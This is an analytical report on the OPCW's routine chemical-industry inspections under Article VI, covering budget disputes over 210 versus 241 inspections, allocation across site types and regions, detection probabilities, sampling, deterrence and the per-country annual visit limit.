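India has pressed in at least two meetings for a return to 241 inspections a year. The draft budget before the Executive Council in October 2025 included only 210 for 2026, which the Indian delegation called regrettable in *Administrative and Financial Matters*. India argued that 241 inspections would fit within "zero nominal growth", a budget that doesn't rise in cash terms. It added that inspections are part of the OPCW's core mandate, and that returning to 241 should not count as an increase because it would restore an earlier level.

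India also said that the Conference had already set the number at 241 in its 2023 decision. That overstates the decision, which approved numbers only for 2024 and 2025 and expressed an expectation about 2026. But governments that had accepted a temporary cut could reasonably complain when it lasted longer than they had been told to expect.

After losing the argument over 2026, India urged the Secretariat to carry out all 241 inspections in 2027. It did so in a November statement to the Conference, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*. India suggested covering any shortfall with the 2024 surplus, which consists largely of membership contributions that arrived too late to spend that year. It also asked the Secretariat to look for savings in administration.

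Britain also supports 241 inspections a year. In his March 2026 *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Chris Rampling said that restoring that number would help give the organisation the resources to do its job. He also asked for more money from the regular budget for the OPCW's missions in Syria. If the total budget does not grow, spending more on one will leave less for the other.

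The budgets give India's cost argument some support. The figures below are the amounts the Conference initially approved for verification, which includes work on old and abandoned weapons as well as visits to industry.

| Budget year | Article VI inspections | Verification budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200 | €32.8 million |
| 2025 | 200 | €33.9 million |
| 2026 | 210 | €33.2 million |
| 2027 | 241 | €34.2 million |

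The verification budget rose by €1.1 million between 2024 and 2025, but the number of inspections it covered did not increase. Between 2025 and 2027 the budget rises by only €0.3 million, or 1 per cent, while the number of inspections rises by 41, or a fifth.

This argument does not allow for rising prices, or for actual spending that differs from the budget. If prices rose by 2 per cent a year, the 2027 verification budget would buy about 3 per cent less than the 2025 one. The Secretariat could therefore be short of money even with a budget that satisfies zero nominal growth, because it would have to carry out a fifth more inspections with less real money. It would have to make each inspection cheaper or cut something else.

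Some states also pay late, but even approved inspections need cash in the year they take place. When the Conference adopted the budget in November 2025, 32 states were behind with their contributions. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), late payments in 2025 forced the organisation to take €3 million from its reserve, and it narrowly avoided taking more in November.

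In the same March 2026 statement, the Director-General warned that worsening security, higher travel and mission costs, and restrictions in several countries might prevent the Secretariat from completing all 210 inspections planned for that year. At the time, seven OPCW staff were waiting in Damascus until they could travel safely back to the Netherlands. Inspections were not yet behind schedule. The Secretariat had completed 45 by 10 March, which is 21 per cent of the year's plan in 19 per cent of the year.

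The Conference had described its 2027 budget as preliminary and said it would reassess the organisation's finances during 2026. It expected the 2024 surplus to cover the rise of about €0.9 million in members' contributions from 2026, if states agreed. India had suggested something similar.

The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue of papers on chemical and biological weapons, lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on the draft 2027 budget. It gives only the decision's title, not the number of inspections. The 241 in the table above is therefore the number approved in November 2025, which the review may have changed.

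Even 241 inspections would not match the 2018 rate of 5 per cent, because there are more sites now. Matching it would take about 252.

### Which sites get the visits

The total number of inspections matters less if states don't also consider how the OPCW divides them among types of site. The OPCW strongly favours Schedules 1 and 2, and in 2025 it moved a little further in that direction. If it spread 200 inspections in proportion to the number of sites, Schedule 1 would get one, Schedule 2 nine, Schedule 3 fifteen and OCPFs 175.

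| | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Interval at the 2024 pace | Interval at the 2025 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 11 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 49 | 5.5 years | 4.7 years |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 10 | 37 years | 37 years |
| OCPF | 137 | 130 | 32 years | 34 years |

Both sets of intervals use the number of sites at the end of 2024, so they differ only because the number of inspections changed. The 2025 inspections took place in 39 countries. Inspectors made seven more visits to Schedule 2 sites than in 2024, an increase of a sixth, and seven fewer to OCPFs, a decrease of a twentieth.

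The OPCW gave no reason for the change. It may have had more new Schedule 2 sites to visit for the first time, or it may have decided from its risk assessment that more repeat visits were needed. Member states had consulted in 2024 on how the Secretariat assesses risk and selects sites under Schedule 2, and on how well its selection of OCPFs was working. The shift could also be ordinary variation, since there are only two years to compare.

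Schedule 3 sites are inspected at a slightly lower rate than OCPFs, which seems odd because Schedule 3 includes chemicals that armies have used as weapons. But the difference is tiny, and one or two more visits to Schedule 3 sites would have closed it in 2024.

If the OPCW carries out 241 inspections in 2027, it will have 41 more to allocate than in 2025. Giving them all to OCPFs would cut the interval between inspections there from 34 years to 26. Giving them all to Schedule 2 sites would cut that interval from 4.7 years to 2.5, about the same as for Schedule 1. The argument for choosing Schedule 2 sites is that they hold chemicals more closely related to chemical weapons and that inspectors have stronger rights to see records there. Others could argue for OCPFs because the OPCW is unlikely to look at the equipment at most of them in the next twenty years.

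## What the inspections find, and how likely they are to catch a violation

The OPCW recorded no uncertainties (findings that leave compliance unproven) in its 200 Article VI inspections in 2024. Inspectors raised a less serious finding, an "issue requiring further attention", in 11 inspections. In 108, a little over half, they recommended that the government add information to its declarations. They took and analysed samples in six inspections.

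Earlier years look similar. The figures below for 2015 to 2017 come from the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities* for each year, published the following year.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article VI inspections | 241 | 241 | 241 | 241 | 196 | 200 |
| With an uncertainty | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| With an issue requiring further attention | 10 | 19 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
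| With a request for more information | – | – | – | 180 | 116 | 108 |
| With sampling and analysis | 11 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6 |

For 2015 to 2018, the OPCW reported that its inspectors had met the aims of every inspection, but it did not give the number of uncertainties. That number was probably zero, since a team that could not rule out a violation at a site would not have met its aims.

The share of inspections with a request for more information fell from 75 per cent in 2018 to 54 per cent in 2024. Governments may be filling in their declarations more carefully. Part of the fall may also come from changes to the forms, because the OPCW used a different label for these requests in 2018 ("gather further information") and revised its report templates in 2023 and 2024. The figures for 2015 to 2017 (179, 179 and 152) are not comparable because they count individual requests, and one inspection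 can produce several.

The OPCW publishes these numbers without describing the individual cases. It says the requests for more information typically concern problems with declarations, and an issue can be as ordinary as a badly wrong tonnage. Most of what inspectors find therefore appears to be faulty paperwork, although the counts alone are not enough to rule out that one of the 11 issues in 2024 began with something more suspicious.

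### Where the issues arise

Between 2015 and 2018, an inspection of a Schedule 2 site was nearly ten times as likely to raise an issue as an inspection of an OCPF.

| 2015 to 2018 | Inspections | Raised an issue | Included sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 44 | 2 (5%) | 0 |
| Schedule 2 | 168 | 38 (23%) | 33 (20%) |
| Schedule 3 | 76 | 9 (12%) | 1 (1%) |
| OCPF | 676 | 16 (2%) | 7 (1%) |
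| All categories | 964 | 65 (7%) | 41 (4%) |

Inspectors find few issues at OCPFs partly because governments have to declare so little about them. The declaration gives only a production range, so if a factory that believes it made 450 tonnes really made 950, its declared range of 200 to 1,000 tonnes is still correct. Declarations for Schedule 2 chemicals are far more detailed, which leaves many more figures to get wrong, and inspectors have a stronger right to see the records behind them. The difference in the number of issues therefore doesn't mean that companies with Schedule 2 chemicals are less careful.

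If inspections in each category had raised issues at the same rate as in 2015 to 2018, about 30 would have done so in 2023 and 2024, but 21 did. Declarations may have improved, but with numbers this small the difference could also be due to chance.

### The chance of reaching a violating plant

Suppose that one of the 4,441 inspectable OCPFs is secretly making a nerve agent, and that every OCPF has the same chance of a visit. With 137 inspections a year, inspectors have a 3.1 per cent chance of visiting the plant in any one year. The chance that they don't visit it in ten years is 0.969^10, or 73 per cent, which leaves a 27 per cent chance of at least one visit. That chance reaches 50 per cent after about 22 years.

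A visit does not guarantee that inspectors will notice anything, and there may be more than one violating plant. A more general formula allows for both:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r* × *n* / *N*)^(*k* × *t*)

- *P* is the detection probability, the chance that at least one inspection in the period reaches a violating site and recognises the violation.
- *n* is the number of OCPF inspections a year (137 in 2024).
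- *N* is the number of inspectable OCPFs (4,441).
- *r* is the chance that inspectors who visit a violating site recognise the violation.
- *k* is the number of violating sites.
- *t* is the length of the period in years.

The formula assumes that each year's selection is independent and that the sites are in violation for the whole period. The table gives the results for ten years.

| Detection probability over ten years | One violating site | Five sites | Ten sites |
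|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors always recognise a violation (*r* = 1) | 27% | 79% | 96% |
| They recognise half (*r* = 0.5) | 14% | 54% | 79% |
| They recognise one in ten (*r* = 0.1) | 3% | 14% | 27% |

Routine inspections are therefore much more likely to find at least one violator than to catch any particular one. If ten sites were violating the Convention and inspectors recognized every violation at the sites they visited, they would almost certainly find at least one violator within ten years. But on average they would visit fewer than three of the ten in that time, and the rest would continue unless the first discovery led investigators to them.

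Because the formula multiplies *r* by *n*, doubling the share of violations that inspectors recognise would help as much as doubling the number of inspections. Raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, would have the same effect as adding 137 OCPF visits a year.

Inspections are less likely to catch short violations. If a plant makes a nerve agent for two months and leaves no trace afterwards, inspectors can catch it only by arriving during those two months, and the chance of that is about 0.5 per cent.

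The odds of a visit are also lower in countries with many plants, because of the limit on visits to each country. A country with 1,000 OCPF and Schedule 3 sites can receive at most 20 visits a year to them, so its average site has at most a 2 per cent chance of a visit each year and an 18 per cent chance over ten years.

Schedule 2 sites are much more likely to be inspected. If the OPCW chose them at random too, the 2024 inspection rate of 18 per cent would give it an 87 per cent chance of inspecting a particular site within ten years. The chance should be higher for the more dangerous sites, since the Secretariat visits them more often.

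### What zero uncertainties can show

If 200 inspections find no uncertainty, statistics can put an upper limit on how many sites are likely to be violating the treaty. If 1.5 per cent of all sites were in violation, a random sample of 200 would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. So if the sample is random and inspectors never miss a violation, we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1.5 per cent of sites are in violation.

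Even if both conditions held, a limit of 1.5 per cent would not be very reassuring, because 1.5 per cent of 5,072 sites is about 75. For OCPFs alone, 137 visits with no uncertainties give a limit of 2.2 per cent, or 96 sites. Adding the 128 OCPF visits of 2023, which also produced no uncertainties, lowers the limit to about 50 sites.

The Secretariat chooses Schedule 2 sites by risk and weights the lottery for OCPFs, so the sample is not random. Choosing by risk should make inspectors more likely to inspect a violator, so a clean record at Schedule 2 sites may be somewhat more reassuring than the calculation implies.

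The greater difficulty is that a government hiding production could choose a plant that inspectors were unlikely to visit. It could use one they had recently inspected, because the lottery gives such plants lower odds of selection, or one it had never declared, which routine inspectors would never visit.

The assumption that inspectors never miss a violation matters even more. If they recognise only one in ten, the limit from the OCPF visits of 2024 rises from 2.2 per cent to about 22 per cent, or 960 sites. Nobody thinks there are 960 secret weapons plants, but that judgement has to rest on evidence other than the inspection results. An inspection that missed a well-hidden violation at a plant with tidy records would count as successful, without even an uncertainty being recorded.

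Most people who follow the subject presumably already think violations at declared factories are rare, and the 2024 results should change their view very little. Suppose someone believes there is a 10 per cent chance that five OCPFs in the world are violating the treaty and a 90 per cent chance that none are. Even if inspectors recognised every violation at the plants they inspected, they would have had an 85 per cent chance of missing all five in 2024. Since inspectors found nothing, this person should lower the 10 per cent only to about 9 per cent.

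### Whether inspectors would recognise a violation

Inspectors are evidently good at spotting honest mistakes, since they ask for a correction or addition on more than half of their visits. Deliberate violations may be harder to spot because someone is trying to hide them.

An OCPF gets at least five days' notice of an inspection. In that time a plant could stop production, move the product elsewhere and flush the equipment. The inspectors then have 24 hours to check a factory they know little about. They would probably notice a crude operation, such as a locked building with unusual ventilation, but a few batches of a precursor made in an ordinary reactor would be much harder to spot.

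The value of *r* also depends on who is cheating. If a company or a terrorist group is using a plant without the government's knowledge, the officials who accompany the inspectors have good reason to help them. If the government itself is responsible, those officials still receive the notice and arrange the visit, and they may control the records. So *r* could be fairly high for a rogue company and low for a government with time to prepare.

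Sampling is the part of an inspection that is hardest to defeat with forged records. Inspectors have used it since 2006, at first only at Schedule 2 sites. They first sampled at a Schedule 3 site and an OCPF in 2015. By the end of 2018, they had taken samples in every country with an inspectable Schedule 2 site.

Sampling almost stopped during the pandemic and had only partly recovered by 2024. Inspectors took samples on two of the 518 visits they made between 2020 and 2023, and on none in 2021 or 2022. In 2024 they took samples on six visits, about half as many as in 2015 or 2016.

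Inspectors took samples at seven of the 676 OCPF inspections from 2015 to 2018, so an inspected plant had about a 1 per cent chance of being sampled. The 24-hour limit does not seem to explain why sampling is so rare, because the OPCW reported in each of those years that teams had completed the OCPF inspections with sampling within that time.

Sampling has limits too. Inspectors identify chemicals on site by comparing their measurements with a library of known substances. According to the OPCW, the library held mass spectrometry data on 4,697 chemicals at the start of 2023. A chemical missing from the library would be harder to identify. Inspectors also have to take the sample from the right place.

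Evidence from Syria suggests that traces can survive for inspectors to find. A special decision of the Executive Council gives teams access to every room at two sites of the Syrian Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a government research body, where they take samples. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites. Separately, the OPCW questioned Syria about a chemical warfare agent in storage containers at a production facility that, according to Syria's declaration, had never made that agent.

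The OPCW says that when inspectors raised the Schedule 2 chemical again in November 2024, six years after detecting a trace of it, they received no new technical information that would allow them to close the case. A government can often offer an innocent explanation or stop answering, which leaves inspectors with a suspicion but no proof.

Sampling also doesn't help if the plant has not yet made anything illegal. Owning equipment that could produce a nerve agent is not a violation, so a government could run an ordinary pesticide factory, pass an inspection and then convert the factory. Inspectors would be unlikely to return soon. From the treaty's entry into force to the end of 2018, they made 2,144 OCPF inspections at 1,895 different sites, so only about one in nine was a return visit.

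The OPCW could estimate *r* by staging mock violations at cooperative plants, sending in teams that did not know which plants were involved, and counting how many of the violations they found. It has run exercises with some of these features. In 2017 its staff practised in Britain on a mock clandestine laboratory with an area for filling munitions. But they were practising for challenge inspections, in which a team already suspects a violation when it arrives, and the OPCW's account of the exercise gives no success rate.

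### Whether the threat of inspection deters

One can accept all of these figures and still defend routine inspections by arguing that catching violators is only part of their purpose. Inspections may also discourage governments from using declared plants for weapons.

A government considering a violation would have to weigh the possible gains against the chance and consequences of exposure. It does not know *r* either, and may overestimate the inspectors. A large weapons programme would probably need several plants for several years. If it used five plants for ten years and inspectors recognised half of violations, the chance of discovery would be 54 per cent, and the discovery of one plant could expose the others. Even a 3 per cent chance might deter a government that had little use for chemical weapons.

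Inspections also make cheating harder. A plant that cheats has to keep false records, prepare its staff to lie and be ready to clean up within five days. A foreign intelligence service might notice a hurried clean-up, and its government could then ask for a challenge inspection.

This reasoning is plausible, but the inspection record does little to confirm it. The absence of known violations at declared plants could mean that inspections deter governments, that no government wanted to use such plants for weapons, or that some governments did use them for weapons and inspectors missed it.

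The pandemic provides a rough test of whether inspections deter violations. There were so few inspections in 2020 and 2021 that a government deterred only by them had an unusually good opportunity to cheat. Inspections in 2023 and 2024 found no sign that any government had done so. But a government might have expected inspections to recover before it could finish. And if five OCPFs had started cheating and continued, the inspections in those two years would have had about a three-in-four chance of missing all five, even if inspectors recognized every violation at the sites they visited.

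Deterrence might also move violations instead of preventing them, because a government that fears being caught at a declared factory can build a secret one. The available evidence on Syria's programme fits this pattern. By the end of 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, adding a chemical weapons production facility, four research and development facilities and work on six warfare agents that it had left out. Nineteen of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised about the declaration were still open.

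More may come to light now that Syria's former government has fallen. The OPCW's Director-General said in October 2025 that teams would most likely find abandoned and very hazardous sites there (OPCW, 2025). According to a briefing transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), at least two of the places the OPCW visited in 2025 might be declarable.

Syria shows that a member state can hide weapons work at undeclared sites, which routine inspections do not cover, however many the OPCW carries out. It is not a clear example of displacement, though, because Syria already had a weapons programme when it joined the treaty in 2013 and so did not choose secret sites in response to routine inspections of its factories.

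Inspections would still be useful if they pushed a government to build a secret plant. It would have to buy equipment, hire chemists and obtain precursors without the cover of a legitimate business, and other governments might notice. Inspections could therefore help catch a violator that inspectors never visit, but the inspection figures would not include such a case.

The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026), a draft covering 2025, also lists regular visits to industrial sites among the activities that help keep chemical weapons out of terrorists' hands. This describes the purpose of the visits, not their measured effect. Inspections could plausibly help prevent theft or diversion from a declared Schedule 2 site, where inspectors can check stocks against records, but this is less plausible for an OCPF.

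### Better declarations and greater confidence

There is stronger evidence that inspections improve declarations. The requests and issues of 2024, and the discovery that three OCPFs were not inspectable, came directly from inspections, and none depended on catching a violator.

The main limit on the benefit is how few sites inspectors visit. If the same share of unvisited sites had incomplete declarations, roughly 2,700 declarations worldwide would need improving. Visits can correct that many only if national officials apply what they learn at one plant to the others in their country.

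Inspections are also not the only thing that keeps declarations accurate. Inspectors raised an issue in 5 per cent of visits in 2023 and 2024, compared with 7 per cent in 2015 to 2018, even though mistakes could have built up between 2020 and 2022, when the OPCW made relatively few visits. Training for national officials and letters from the Secretariat may prevent some of the same mistakes at lower cost, though neither would reveal an undeclared plant as walking round a site can.

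Inspections are also meant to build confidence between governments. A country with a large chemical industry has no other routine way to show its neighbours that its factories are harmless. In 2008 the treaty's members reaffirmed that the Secretariat should report its results in the interests of "transparency and continued assurance of States Parties' compliance". India and Britain have called for 241 inspections a year, which suggests that at least some governments value the inspections.

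Whether the confidence is justified depends on *r*. If inspectors would usually recognise a violation, a clean visit is good evidence about that site, though it provides little evidence about the thousands they did not visit. But clean visits might reassure governments that ought to be worried if inspectors would usually miss a violation.

The absence of challenge inspections can't be used to measure trust. No government requested one in 2023 or 2024, even though the OPCW's investigators concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

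## Whether inspections have followed chemical production to Asia

Asia receives far more inspections than it did when the treaty came into force, but its share of inspections is still smaller than its share of the world's inspectable sites. In 2018 it had 58 per cent of the sites and received 42 per cent of Article VI inspections. The main reason is probably the treaty's limit on how many inspections one country can receive in a year, which matters most in the countries with the most sites.

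### Sales, tonnes and sites

Much of the growth in chemical production since the 1990s has been in Asia. China now has the world's largest chemical industry, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. But a country's share of world production can vary widely depending on whether one measures sales, tonnes or the number of plants.

Suppose one country has one plant that makes 500,000 tonnes of methanol a year and sells it at €300 a tonne. Another has 50 plants that each make 1,000 tonnes of pesticide a year and sell it at €10,000 a tonne. The first country produces ten times the tonnage, but the second has more than three times the sales and 50 times as many sites.

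The number of sites is the most useful measure for planning inspections, because the lottery selects sites and inspectors visit them. The methanol plant would count as one OCPF, the same as the smallest pesticide plant above the threshold. Sales can rise because energy has become more expensive, even if nobody has built a new plant. Tonnage gives great weight to bulk chemicals, including hydrocarbons from exempt plants.

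The OPCW's regional figures are good evidence of whether inspections have followed chemical plants to Asia, but weaker evidence of whether they have followed production, because the figures count sites rather than output.

### Visits and sites by region

The figures for 2018 cover every Article VI inspection that year. The shares come from the OPCW, and the last two columns apply them to the 4,855 sites inspectable at the end of the year.

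| 2018 | Inspections | Share of inspections | Share of inspectable sites | Coverage rate | Revisit interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 102 | 42% | 58% | 4% | 28 years |
| Western Europe and others | 93 | 39% | 32% | 6% | 17 years |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 26 | 11% | 5% | 11% | 9 years |
| Eastern Europe | 17 | 7% | 4% | 9% | 11 years |
| Africa | 3 | 1% | 1% | 6% | 16 years |

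If the OPCW had divided its visits in proportion to each group's number of sites, Asia would have received about 140 instead of 102. A site in the Western group was about 65 per cent more likely to receive a visit than one in Asia. The inspection rates for the three smallest groups are approximate because the OPCW rounds their shares of sites to whole percentages. Africa's rate could be between 4 and 12 per cent.

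These are diplomatic groups, not continents. The Western group includes the United States, Canada and Australia. The Asian group includes Japan, which already had a large chemical industry before the 1990s, as well as China, India and the Gulf states. The Asian group's 58 per cent therefore does not measure how much production has moved to Asia recently.

Some of the gap could come from the mix of sites. Inspectors visit Schedule 2 sites much more often than OCPFs, so a region with few Schedule 2 sites would get fewer visits even if the OPCW treated every region alike. But OCPFs alone also show a gap. The figures below come from the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022 and 2023), which assesses how the Secretariat selects OCPFs.

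| OCPFs only | Share of inspectable sites | Share of visits planned for 2021 | Share of visits planned for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59% | 47% | 51% |
| Western Europe and others | 31% | 35% | 32% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| Africa | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The regional shares of sites were the same when the Secretariat selected plants for 2021 and for 2022. An OCPF in the Western group was about 40 per cent more likely to receive a visit than one in Asia in the 2021 plan, and about 20 per cent more likely in the 2022 plan. In the 2022 plan, Asia was only about 13 visits short of its proportional share of 162.

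The apparent steady progress since 2018 rests on figures that are not comparable. The 2018 figures cover visits that took place in all four categories, while the later ones cover OCPF visits that the Secretariat planned, many of which the pandemic prevented. The Secretariat carried out 38 of the 162 OCPF visits planned for 2021, and none of those 38 were in India.

Without regional production figures on the same basis, it is harder to compare visits with output than with sites. Asia was due to receive 51 per cent of OCPF visits in 2022, but it probably had a larger share of world output, since the group includes China's chemical industry, the world's largest, and those of Japan, India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. If so, Asia's share of visits was lower than its share of output as well as its share of sites. The size of the gap would depend on whether output was measured in sales or tonnes.

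Asia's share of sites has also been stable, at 58 or 59 per cent in each of the three sets of figures (although the 2018 set covers more categories). If plants were still shifting towards Asia between 2018 and 2021, the shift was slow. The *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025) refers to the "changing geographical distribution" of declarable sites, but does not give figures or name the regions that are gaining.

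### India, Britain and China

National figures go back further than the regional ones. India and Britain publish the number of inspections they have received each year since 1997, and their numbers have changed greatly relative to each other.

| Article VI inspections, yearly average | India | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2005 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 2006 to 2014 | 18.3 | 7.4 |
| 2015 to 2019 | 23.4 | 7.6 |
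| 2020 to 2021 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 22.0 | 3.5 |

Britain received more inspections than India in the treaty's first nine years, but from 2015 to 2019 India received three times as many as Britain. India received 22 in each of 2022 and 2023, and 383 in all by 18 June 2024, according to its National Authority for the CWC. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2024) lists six inspections in Britain in 2023: four at OCPFs, one at a plant that processes Schedule 2 chemicals and one at Porton Down.

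Inspections have therefore followed the industry to India to some extent, but part of India's increase came from a change in what the OPCW inspects. Neither country received an OCPF visit before 2003, and OCPFs account for 217 of India's 383 inspections. A country with many ordinary chemical plants would have received more visits once inspectors began going to them, even if it had built no new ones.

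British chemical production, by contrast, has declined, at least by the number of producers. In 1998, 153 British organisations declared production of unlisted organic chemicals, compared with 66 in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The number declaring Schedule 3 production fell from 14 to none.

Inspectors made six OCPF visits in Britain in both 2007 and 2024, although the number of organisations declaring such production fell from 125 to 69. Each declared producer's chance of a visit therefore rose from about 5 to 9 per cent a year.

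UNODA reports that China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, which is the main published figure for the country. The OPCW had carried out about 4,760 Article VI inspections worldwide by the end of that year, so roughly one in ten had been in China. About one in twelve had been in India. Britain had received 168, or 3.5 per cent, although it had only about 1.5 per cent of the world's Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs in 2024.

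China's share of all inspections since 1997 does not show its current share, because its industry was smaller in the early years. These numbers are also not enough to calculate a coverage rate for China or India. The OPCW shows each country's numbers of sites and inspections only as unlabelled points on a chart. India publishes how many inspections it has received but not how many sites it has, and Britain counts organisations rather than sites.

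### The limit on visits to one country

Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the annual limit on a country's combined Schedule 3 and OCPF visits at

*L* = 3 + 0.05 × *n*, or 20 if that is lower

where *n* is the number of those sites the country has declared. The two figures are equal at 340 sites, because 3 + 0.05 × 340 = 20. Above that number, a country can build as many plants as it likes without receiving any more visits.

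| Declared sites | Most visits in a year | Highest possible coverage | Shortest possible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 5 years |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 13 years |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% | 17 years |
| 655 | 20 | 3.1% | 33 years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 50 years |
| 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% | 75 years |

The maximum share of a country's sites that can be inspected falls as the number of sites rises, even below 340, because the three extra visits allowed to every country add a lot to the share when it has 20 sites but very little when it has 300. Above 340 sites, the share falls faster because the number of visits stops growing.

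The limit therefore lowers coverage when production becomes concentrated in one country. Inspectors can make up to 40 visits a year to 1,000 plants split evenly between two countries, but only 20 if all the plants are in one country.

It also means that identical plants can have very different chances of inspection. If all British sites had equal odds, Holme Works, the hypothetical malathion factory, would have had a nearly 9 per cent chance in 2024. If its owner moved it to a country with 1,000 sites, the average chance there would be at most 2 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one inspection would fall from 59 per cent to 18 per cent.

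The limit does not affect most countries with large industries. In 2024 the OPCW visited 3.1 per cent of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs worldwide. The limit forces a country below that average rate only if it has more than about 655 such sites.

However, this threshold falls as the OPCW carries out more inspections. In 2018 it made 188 visits to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, equal to 4.1 per cent of all such sites, and a country with more than about 490 sites could not have received its proportional share. If states restore the total to 241, any extra OCPF or Schedule 3 visits would have to go to countries below their limits, not to those already receiving 20, so the gap in coverage between the largest producers and everyone else would grow.

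Visits to Schedule 1 and 2 sites do not count towards the limit, so the OPCW could send more inspectors to a large country by visiting its Schedule 2 sites more often. This would not increase inspections of its ordinary chemical plants.

### Evidence that the limit matters

India's record suggests that the limit on visits has constrained it in some years. India received a combined 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF visits in 2014 and again in 2017, and 19 in four other years between 2012 and 2019. It has never received more than 20. To be allowed 20 visits, India must have declared at least about 340 sites of these two types.

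India also received a larger share of Schedule 2 inspections, which don't count towards the limit, than of inspections at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, which do. Between 2015 and 2018 it received 22 of the OPCW's 168 Schedule 2 inspections (13 per cent) and 69 of the 752 inspections at the other sites (9 per cent). This difference is consistent with the limit holding down India's visits, though India may simply have a larger share of the world's Schedule 2 sites than of the others.

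The strongest evidence comes from the OPCW's comparison of selected plants before and after it applies its limit on inspections per country. The lottery first selects sites without regard to regional balance. If it selects more sites in a country than the limit allows, the Secretariat reassigns the excess inspections to other countries in the order of selection.

The OPCW calculated the correlation between the number of sites in each country and the number of visits there. A coefficient of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line. For 2022, the coefficient was 0.98 for the sites that the lottery selected and 0.89 for the visits that remained after reallocation. For 2021, the figures were 0.95 and 0.79. The lottery's selections therefore match the distribution of plants quite closely, but the limit then weakens that match.

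One year's figure for one country can still mislead, because the selection is partly random. Countries with between 105 and 160 OCPFs were due to receive from two to nine visits each in 2022. India received 20 visits that counted toward the limit in 2017, 12 in 2018 and 19 in 2019, and its industry is unlikely to have shrunk and recovered that quickly.

### Plants that inspectors have never visited

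The effect of the limit builds up over time. Inspectors have now been to nearly every OCPF in many small countries but have hardly begun visiting those in a few large ones.

When preparing the lottery, the Secretariat divides each country's never-inspected OCPFs into three equal groups according to how relevant their equipment and activities seem. For the 2022 selection, three quarters of the 79 countries with inspectable sites had no more than three plants in any group. Four countries had between 50 and 350 plants in each group.

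If the largest of those countries was close to the top of the range, it had about 1,050 OCPFs that no inspector had ever visited. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need more than 50 years to visit them all once, even if the country built no new plants and inspectors never revisited any. The OPCW does not name the four countries, but China is presumably one of them.

The backlog may also be growing. The top of the range rose from 330 plants per group in the 2021 selection to 350 a year later, which would mean about 60 more unvisited plants in the largest country. However, the OPCW may have rounded the figures, and the pandemic had stopped most inspections in between.

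There were roughly 4,300 inspectable OCPFs in the world, so a country with 1,050 of them would have about a quarter. If every plant had equal odds, the lottery would select about 40 of that country's plants in a plan of 162 visits. Under the limit, at least 20 of those visits would have to go to other countries.

Some of them would go to other Asian countries, which may be why Asia as a whole was only 13 visits short of its proportional share in the 2022 plan. The regional figures can therefore understate the problem, because Asia could receive its proportional share of visits while the country with the most plants received half of its own share.

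The Secretariat expects that within a few years another 15 countries will have few or no unvisited OCPFs, and only four or five will still have many. Member states discussed this in October 2021. Some had already complained about how often inspectors returned to the same plants.

In 2019 the Secretariat changed its random selection of plants so that a plant was less likely to be chosen again soon after an inspection. It planned repeat visits to 34 OCPFs in 2020, 27 in 2021 and 16 in 2022. But as small countries run out of unvisited plants, more of the visits there will have to be repeats.

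### Geographic balance or industrial capacity

Member states have asked the OPCW to spread inspections across countries rather than follow the distribution of plants as closely as possible. In 2011 the Executive Council approved guidelines under which at least half of the countries with inspectable sites, and preferably 60 per cent, should receive an inspection each year. The 2021 plan covered 56 per cent of these countries and the 2022 plan covered 53 per cent, or 42 of the 79.

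There is a good case for spreading visits in this way, because the treaty binds governments, and a government whose plants are never inspected faces no routine outside check on its compliance. Under the 2022 plan, 37 countries with inspectable sites would have gone the year without an Article VI inspection. An extra visit also adds more coverage in a country with few plants, since it reaches a third of the OCPFs in a country with three but only a thousandth in a country with 1,000.

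Inspections also give national officials practice in declaring plants and receiving inspectors. Officials in a small country may need this practice more than those in India, who receive about 20 teams a year. Countries that produce a lot of chemicals might also be less willing to accept inspections if they thought other countries were escaping them. The limit protects these large producers from hosting a very large share of the world's inspections.

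The argument for concentrating inspections where industrial capacity is greatest is that a violation could be easier to hide there. A country with 1,000 declared plants has more equipment and chemists than a country with three, and each of its ordinary plants is much less likely to be inspected.

Spreading visits across countries does not necessarily make the OPCW less likely to find a violation. If every plant were equally likely to be in violation, inspectors would be as likely to find a violation at a plant in Uruguay as at one in China. Moving 20 visits from one country to the other would change which violators they found, but not how many they found on average.

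This argument fails if governments respond to the odds of inspection. Any government can work out the limit, and one with many plants might be more tempted to cheat because of it. The argument is also weaker for repeat visits. Inspectors who have recently checked the records and equipment at a plant in a small country will probably learn less by returning than by going to a plant that no inspector has seen.

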